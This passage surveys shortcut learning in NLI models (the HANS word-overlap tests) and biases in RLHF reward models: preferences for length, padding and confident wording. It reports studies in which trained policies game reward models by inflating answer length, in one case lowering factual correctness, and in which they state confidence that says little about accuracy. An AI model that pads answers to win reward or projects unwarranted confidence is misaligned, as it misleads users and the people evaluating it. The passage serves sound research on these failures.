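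Just over half of the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic. In these 133, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit them by learning a second rule, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for all other pairs. That leaves 128 counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 3,000. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which a model can't get right without using word order.

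SNLI is similar. Gururangan and colleagues found full overlap in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others, so about 96% of the hypotheses with full overlap are entailed.

The imbalance probably comes from the writing task. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers overused overlap to save effort when they wrote entailed hypotheses. Few workers would think to write a false or uncertain hypothesis using exactly the same words as the premise. Because MultiNLI draws on several genres, McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the shortage of counterexamples is a general result of collecting data this way.

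New datasets can contain the cue too. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule based only on word overlap. The rule computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of sentences, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that occur in either. It labels the pairs with the highest values "entailment", the middle ones "contradiction" and the lowest "neutral". Its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the labels, was 57% on the unfiltered data. After filtering, it was 54% on the normal test set and 40% on the hard one.

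### The HANS test set

An ordinary test set hardly penalises a model for following the heuristics, because it contains as few counterexamples as the training data. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which half of the examples contradict the heuristics.

HANS has ten sentence templates for each of its three heuristics, five where the premise entails the hypothesis and five where it doesn't. In one non-entailment template for the subsequence heuristic, the premise is a noun, a preposition, a second noun and a verb, and the hypothesis keeps only the second noun and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so overlap doesn't help predict the label within HANS. A model that predicts entailment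 from overlap alone scores 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other.

Several controls rule out other explanations for a model's answers:

- Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs it appears with. Without this control, a model could reject a sentence about a book reading a student because it is absurd.
- Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction that the test needs. "Believed", for example, can precede a noun ("believed the lawyer") or a clause ("believed the lawyer saw the officer").
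- Examples for one heuristic never fall under a narrower one.

HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a reader would normally assume that the actor did not.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN combines them according to the sentence's grammatical structure, and BERT had learned from a large amount of text before its NLI training. On the entailed pairs in HANS, all four scored between 93% and 100% for every heuristic. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

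| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

DA was bound to fail on many of these pairs, since it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM did no better, even though it has access to word order. BERT's accuracy varied greatly between templates. It was right about half the time on clauses that follow "if" or "unless", and 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, its accuracy was 0%.

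BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MultiNLI did too little to make the model use this knowledge for inference. SPINN's slightly better results on two of the heuristics suggest that the data contain some evidence against the shortcuts and that a model with a suitable structure can use it.

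HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Online workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the rest (77%), while BERT averaged 97% and 12%, a gap that difficult sentences alone would not produce.

### Training on counterexamples

If the shortage of counterexamples causes the problem, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, and retrained the models on the combined data. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS, and their accuracy on MultiNLI rose by 0.3 points. But DA scored only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by six points.

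These scores could mean that the models had memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the thirty templates out of the training data and testing the models on those six. In some cases BERT generalised well. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, even though the added examples contained no swaps. It also learned to treat adverbs differently depending on their meaning. On sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which don't entail that the artists saw them, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. On sentences with adverbs like "certainly", which do entail the rest of the sentence, it fell only slightly, from 100% to 96%.

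In other cases BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut. In one experiment, the extra training included passive sentences only with hypotheses they did not entail. BERT's accuracy on passives that did entail their hypotheses fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Another experiment included only passives that entailed their hypotheses, and BERT scored 0% on those that did not. A third included no examples of clauses introduced by words like "unless" or "because". BERT scored 100% on the "unless" type, where the clause is not entailed, but only 3% on the "because" type, where it is, down from 100% before the extra training.

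Adding data can therefore create cues, just as deleting data can. A construction that appears with only one label predicts that label, even if the examples containing it were added to remove a different predictor.

McCoy and colleagues also tried a test set of comparisons from another research group. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. On short non-entailed pairs of this kind, the HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones, it rose only from 26% to 33%. Most HANS sentences are short, which may be why the benefit carried over mainly to short pairs.

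*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* used a less direct remedy, rearranging the syntax of existing MultiNLI sentences instead of using the HANS templates. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, list the result as a rise in BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 57% to 65%, with no change on MultiNLI. This is probably a fairer estimate of what augmentation can do than results from training on the test's own templates.

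### Shortcut or unfamiliar grammar?

Reliance on word overlap may not be the only cause of a model's low HANS score. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that many non-entailed HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs of probability. A model could fail on these pairs because it hasn't learned how the constructions affect inference.

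Researchers compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. RoBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model than BERT, scored 56.2% on non-entailed HANS pairs and 93.6% on non-entailed pairs from the MultiNLI subset. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. If high overlap were enough to make these models answer "entailment", they should have done badly on both sets.

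This is good evidence that HANS exaggerates how often the shortcut causes errors on text like MultiNLI, but the MultiNLI subset may understate the problem. A six-word hypothesis can share five words (83%) with its premise and have "not" as its sixth. A model could then answer correctly by using the negation cue. The same is true of pairs where only the premise contains a negation, which made up half of McCoy and colleagues' counterexamples. Some of the 93.6% may therefore reflect the negation shortcut offsetting the overlap shortcut.

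Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain all of the HANS results. Subject-object swaps use very simple sentences, and BERT got every one wrong. Passives appear in both the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS, and BERT scored 100% on the entailed passives and 0% on the others. If its only problem had been interpreting passives, it should have made mistakes in both halves. A more plausible reading, which combines the two explanations, is that a model that hasn't learned what a construction implies relies on word overlap, which always favours entailment.

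### Results for newer models

Standard training on MultiNLI still produces the shortcut in small models. Min and colleagues retrained BERT ten times, and the models averaged 52% on HANS because they answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. They trained for three passes through the data, as earlier studies had done, and mention that training for more than ten gives significantly better HANS results. This would fit Lim and colleagues' account that a network learns widely shared cues before rarer patterns.

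Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) got 52.4% with BERT and 74.5% with RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, in *UNMASK*. They also tested the cause more directly. In their system, a language model proposes surface patterns that might predict a label, and a program checks which ones do. The system selected ten patterns from MultiNLI, including three forms of lexical overlap. A language model then edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern dropped, they concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern.

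BERT and RoBERTa both relied on all three forms of overlap. BERT also relied on three patterns associated with contradiction, but RoBERTa did not. These findings are stronger evidence than a low test score because they come from comparing two versions of the same example. They still aren't conclusive, since an edit that removes shared words also changes other things about the sentence. The best of several corrective training methods raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 65.0%, with a loss of at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

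Small models remain in use partly because developers train them to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, paraphrase each training example several times and give it less weight if the larger model's answer changes between versions. This raised accuracy on out-of-distribution NLI tests by an average of 4.3 points over ordinary distillation. Paraphrasing can produce entailed pairs with few words in common, but it is less likely to produce non-entailed pairs with the same words, which MultiNLI lacks most.

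Large language models can answer HANS questions from a prompt, without training on MultiNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 was right on 100% of non-entailed pairs for the overlap heuristic, 73.5% for subsequence and 80% for constituent. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 41%, 54% and 35%. When the prompt included three worked examples from MultiNLI, its scores fell to 4%, 3% and 2%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs rose to nearly 100%. Written reasoning didn't always help. Given a premise in which a manager near a professor recommended some bankers, Gemini-Pro reasoned that "the professor recommended the bankers" restated the premise.

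GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI in Min and colleagues' tests. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom, raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues attribute both changes to the diagrams making small differences between sentences more prominent, which led GPT-4o to reject more hypotheses. A higher HANS score can therefore come from a general tendency to answer "no". GPT-4o is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its 82% is a poor estimate of how they would score.

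Overlap may also inflate large models' results on other tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to do better on metaphorical inference pairs when the two sentences were more alike, and suggests that overlap may explain some of their strong results. The evidence is only a correlation, and accuracy also tended to be lower for longer sentences.

Further training on an NLI dataset can leave even a model with 32 billion parameters scoring much lower on HANS than on that dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo2 32B on just 128 examples at a time. After training on examples from MultiNLI, it scored 87.4% on MultiNLI and 61.5% on HANS. After training on examples from SNLI, it scored 98.0% on SNLI and 66.7% on HANS. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

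Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether progress on one unfamiliar test predicts progress on another. They tracked each model through training and subtracted the part of each test score that the model's accuracy on the training task predicted. The remaining scores were positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern changed from model to model. A model that improves on HANS may therefore still fail on another test with high word overlap.

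## Longer answers score higher

Length is probably the best-studied cue in reward models, while in SNLI hypothesis length was one of many cues. Researchers had long noticed that answers get longer during reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came only from longer answers, and traced most of the problem to the reward model, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed the training algorithm.

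They used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the answers come from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the one with more upvotes in each pair counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers but was instructed to be, for example, unhelpful in one of them, and the other counts as preferred. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, both starting from Llama-7B. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time.

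| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

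In the first and third rows, WebGPT's judges preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores follow length closely. Both can be true because the correlation depends on what else the model has learned. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus per token would have a correlation of 1 with length and would still be right on only 55.7% of pairs. The WebGPT model's accuracy is only six percentage points higher, so it had learned little else that would weaken the correlation.

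For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. Training that improves answers without lengthening them raises the average within bins, while training that only lengthens answers moves them into higher-scoring bins and leaves those averages unchanged. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

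This estimate is rough for WebGPT and Stack, because few bins contain many answers from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to grow.

One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence that adults have developed muscle memory that prevents involuntary movement. After PPO, it gave much the same reason, added discomfort, fear of falling, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that not rolling out was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The second answer is several times as long, and its conclusion is less relevant to the question.

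### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and used a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length formula gives the highest reward to answers of exactly $L$ tokens. The target was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and training kept the usual KL penalty. A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, compared each policy's answers with those of the model before PPO. Policies trained on the length formula won 56%, 59% and 64% of these comparisons, respectively, while those trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%.

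The simulated judges may prefer long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the original WebGPT model and kept the longest of eight answers, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the length-trained policy also gave shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won more often, 64% against 52%.

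The KL penalty seems to matter. Without it, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding is improbable under the original model and so incurs a large penalty, which pushes the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text instead. If so, the "length-only" policies were learning to write fuller answers, some of which may actually have been better. The result still reflects poorly on the learned reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs and barely improved on a formula that ignores the answer's content.

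### How a mild preference grows under optimisation

A short calculation shows why a preference of 63% in the data can matter so much. Let the reward depend on length alone, $r = b\,l$, where $l$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that the longer answer wins 63.1% of pairs, as in RLCD, and that the two answers always differ by 20 tokens. The 20 tokens are an assumption to keep the sums simple. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

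$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-20b}} = 0.631 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{1}{20}\ln\frac{0.631}{0.369} \approx 0.027$$

So each token adds 0.027 to the reward, and an answer 200 tokens longer scores about 5.4 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by the exponential of this difference, or about 210.

The judges favoured 20 extra tokens by odds of only 1.7 to 1. The fitted reward multiplies the odds by the same factor for every further 20 tokens, so it predicts odds of about 210 to 1 ($1.71^{10}$) in favour of 200 extra tokens. But no pair in this imaginary dataset differs by more than 20 tokens, so the data contain no evidence about a difference of 200. People might well like a slightly fuller answer and dislike a rambling one. A reward that is linear in length can't represent both preferences, and reinforcement learning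 pushes the policy towards lengths that the judges' comparisons don't cover.

With Singhal and colleagues' usual $\beta$ of 0.04, even a 20-token difference would multiply the odds by about 670,000. Their RLCD answers grew from 59 to 94 tokens on average, so real training stops far short of this optimum, probably in part because the runs capped answer length.

Answers can also get longer under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

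### Why reward models pick up length

Singhal and colleagues first tried to fix the reinforcement learning stage, for example by strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length or removing long answers from training. In every run where the reward still rose, the answers ended up longer than before PPO. This suggested that the problem came from the reward model, so they studied how it learns.

They trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded each pair's margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, averaged over all passes but the first. A large positive margin means that the model scored the preferred answer much higher, and a large negative one means that it scored the other answer much higher. Most margins were close to zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. The higher the margin, the more often the preferred answer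 was the longer one. In pairs with large negative margins, the answer the judge had rejected was usually the longer one.

Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominates training. However, any model that relies on length will be confidently right when the longer answer is preferred and confidently wrong when the shorter one is, whatever made it rely on length. This pattern is therefore good evidence that a model relies on length, but weaker evidence that the easy pairs are the cause.

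Retraining on low-confidence pairs, about half of each dataset, is a more direct test. If the correlation between score and length came only from the easy pairs, this should have removed most of it. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, so the WebGPT model also learns to favour length from the harder pairs.

They changed the data in two other ways. *Length balancing* discards pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. For example, if the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer more often than it is 20 tokens shorter, some of the pairs where it is longer are discarded. *Random pairing* adds pairs in which a prompt's rejected answer is labelled as preferred over an answer to a different prompt. A poor answer to the prompt is usually better than a good answer to a different one, whichever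 is longer, so length does little to predict the preferred answer in these pairs. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation of its scores with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

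Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, which left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted the label in the balanced data. The model may have learned another property, such as the amount of detail, that still predicted the label and tends to increase with length.

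Random pairing reduced the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but a lower correlation didn't reliably produce shorter answers. On RLCD, answers from the policy trained with random pairings averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 for the standard policy, and the simulated judges preferred the standard policy's answers. Balancing on Stack gave the best result. That policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy's.

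Whether longer answers score higher or lower depends on what the judges were asked to reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), perhaps because short refusals are usually harmless, and the policy trained on it didn't write longer answers.

### Newer reward models

These experiments date from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for *length bias*, a difference in score caused by length when answer quality is the same. Four of the five were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

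The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made much longer and stay correct. Each problem had three solutions written by a small language model: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The experiment measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, which padding shouldn't change.

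| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

On these problems, the older DeBERTa model does no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the lengths are similar. When one solution is padded, it picks that one because it is long. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 points when the correct solution is padded, so it often scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated the data to remove the old bias.

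I̶t would be too simple to conclude that leading reward models now dislike length.

Given 64 answers to each ordinary chat prompt, four of the five models, including all three Skywork models, scored longer answers slightly higher. Among 64 unedited GSM8K solutions, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length. The penalty in the padding experiment may therefore be due more to padded prose than to length itself. The rewriting could also have introduced errors, although the instruction was to keep the answer the same.

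Other maths reward models still favour length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They lengthened steps without changing the meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model write a wordier version, and the longer steps consistently scored higher. A reward model's length bias on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its bias on other kinds of text, or to another model's bias.

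### Length growth in recent training

A weak preference for length can still have a large effect on a policy. Much recent training uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The update for answer $i$ depends on its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that four equally good answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and that the differences come only from length. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be exactly the same if the scores were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by $\sigma$ turns a tiny length bonus into a full-sized training signal.

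Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on chat prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. In Fein and colleagues' test, that reward model had given lower scores to padded maths solutions but slightly higher scores to longer answers on chat prompts. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the average answer length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

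They then trained the same model with a reward that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to its group:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ the group's average. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. After training with this rescaled reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training, and the benchmark score was 92.8. The improvement evidently didn't require the extra thousand tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, extra length seems to have lowered the score. Plain GRPO lengthened that model's answers on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The rescaled reward raised the score to 44.1.

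Answers that get longer during training don't prove that a reward model is biased, though. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, rewarding correct final answers instead of using a learned reward model. Under plain GRPO, its solutions on the MATH500 benchmark grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. They attributed this growth to inefficient reasoning. On harder competition problems, the same training made solutions shorter and more accurate.

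Rubrics can also encourage length. In rubric-based training, each prompt has a list of weighted criteria. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical questions, and its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

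Longer answers probably score higher because of how the criteria are weighted. About 90% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Under 9% goes to criteria that reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. In a rubric with nine criteria of the first kind and one of the second, all equally weighted, extra text can meet more of the nine and rarely undoes one already met. If a new paragraph meets two more of the nine but contains a falsehood that breaks the tenth, the reward still rises by 0.1.

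Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Over training, answers met more of the criteria that reward content (from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight) and slightly fewer of the others (from 51.6% to 49.6%). For a given prompt, meeting the content criteria correlated with length (0.53), while meeting the others did not. They note that this is only a correlation, and they didn't train on a rubric with different proportions of the two kinds of criteria to see whether answers would stay short.

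The longer answers were also worse by other standards. Three strong language models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. The verifier in this run was already strong and the rubric itself rewarded adding material, so a more accurate verifier wouldn't fix this.

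### When a longer answer is a better one

Some researchers don't accept that length is a shortcut, because a longer answer often contains more information and people may prefer it for that reason. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) separates the desirability of an answer from the amount of information in it. According to Fein and colleagues, the paper argues that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain length bias well. In the answer about South Africa's president, GPT-4's advice to check recent sources added information as well as words, whereas stating Cyril Ramaphosa's name three times would only have made the answer longer.

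Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the prompt. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. A correction that suppresses length on every prompt would then do damage on the first kind.

Bu and colleagues' main evidence comes from WebGPT, which they split into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the length-sensitive pairs wrong and 64% of the length-neutral ones. After length balancing, the error rates were 44% and 37%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. They take this as a sign of overcorrection. But they made the split by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by reading the prompts. A model that favours long answers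 will do well on pairs where the longer answer won, whether the judge wanted detail or was simply impressed by length, and the split doesn't separate these two cases.

Two other results support them better. In a dataset of online forum posts, the correlation between people's ratings and length varied across topics such as cooking, baking, academia and legal advice, and a post's topic doesn't depend on which answer won. They also built a reward model that learns from the prompt how much weight to give length. Policies trained on it wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model and 125 for the length-balanced one. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the adaptive policy to the ordinary one in 37% of cases and the reverse in 28%. It preferred the ordinary policy to the balanced one in 45% of cases and the reverse in 25%. A judge that simply favoured longer answers would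 have preferred the ordinary policy in both comparisons, so the adaptive policy's intermediate length probably did suit the prompts better.

I find no real conflict between these results and the evidence of bias.

People can prefer longer answers for their content, but a reward model trained on their choices can still give extra credit for padding. Fein and colleagues therefore ask only that length alone never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, not that scores ignore length altogether. This is fairly easy to test in maths, because padding a solution doesn't change its final answer. When a question is open-ended, nearly every sentence added to an answer also changes its content, so it is much harder to say how much of the longer answer's higher score is deserved.

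## Confident wording, jargon and formatting

Tone is easier to isolate than length, because adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a short answer makes it sound less confident without changing its facts. Fein and colleagues used this to test whether their five reward models penalise doubt. They first defined how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank four answers to a question, from best to worst:

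1. A correct answer stated directly
2. A correct answer with a hedge
3. A wrong answer with a hedge
4. A wrong answer stated directly

A hedge gives the reader a reason to doubt an answer and check it, which makes a wrong answer less harmful but a correct one slightly less useful.

The Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, gives the same ranking. Let the reward be $1-(c-o)^2$, where $c$ is the probability of being right that the wording implies, and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a direct answer implies 95% and a hedged one 60%. The reward is then 0.998 for a direct right answer, 0.84 for a hedged right answer, 0.64 for a hedged wrong answer and 0.098 for a direct wrong answer. Under this reward, a policy does better on average by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below 77.5%. If the reward model always scores direct wording higher, the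 policy never does better by hedging.

### Direct and hedged answers

The test used questions from four benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge. The direct answers began "The answer is", and the hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The first two columns of the table show averages across the benchmarks. A reward model that always followed the ranking would score 100% in both.

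| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong one | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

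All five models usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. On individual benchmarks, the only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already low.

The preference for direct wording hardly depended on whether a model could recognise the correct answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could tell that answer from a wrong one, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. A reward model that used tone sensibly would have had a much weaker preference for direct wording when it couldn't recognise the correct answer.

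Reward models did somewhat better with explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest score. They then compared that label with whether the reward model had originally picked the correct answer. The two were weakly related for three models, with rank correlations of 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The correlation was below 0.1 for the other two models.

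### Confidence scores and what training does to them

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test earlier, using numbers, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took answer pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer with different scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one the high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. Dropping the instruction weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

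Leng and colleagues also measured what this does to a policy. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on three of their six question sets. The first number in each cell is the calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The second is the AUC, here the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means stated confidence gives no information about correctness.

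| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.093, 0.61 | 0.208, 0.59 | 0.461, 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068, 0.65 | 0.173, 0.58 | 0.425, 0.54 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.096, 0.50 | 0.222, 0.51 | 0.548, 0.52 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.027, 0.61 | 0.121, 0.56 | 0.399, 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but these results don't clearly support that. For this model, the calibration error fell on four of the six sets, partly because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed high. The third row is better evidence. The prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model seldom had one to evaluate. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, the calibration error was higher than before PPO on five of the six sets. The AUC was between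 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, which means the policy's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

The last row suggests that the reward model is the cause. Leng and colleagues trained it further to favour high scores on preferred answers and low scores on rejected ones, then repeated the PPO run with the same prompts. The calibration error was lower on all six sets.

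### When a confident tone is evidence

A judge who can't check an answer has some reason to trust a confident one, because people who write "I'm not sure" are probably wrong more often than people who don't. Tone should matter less when the judge knows more about the question.

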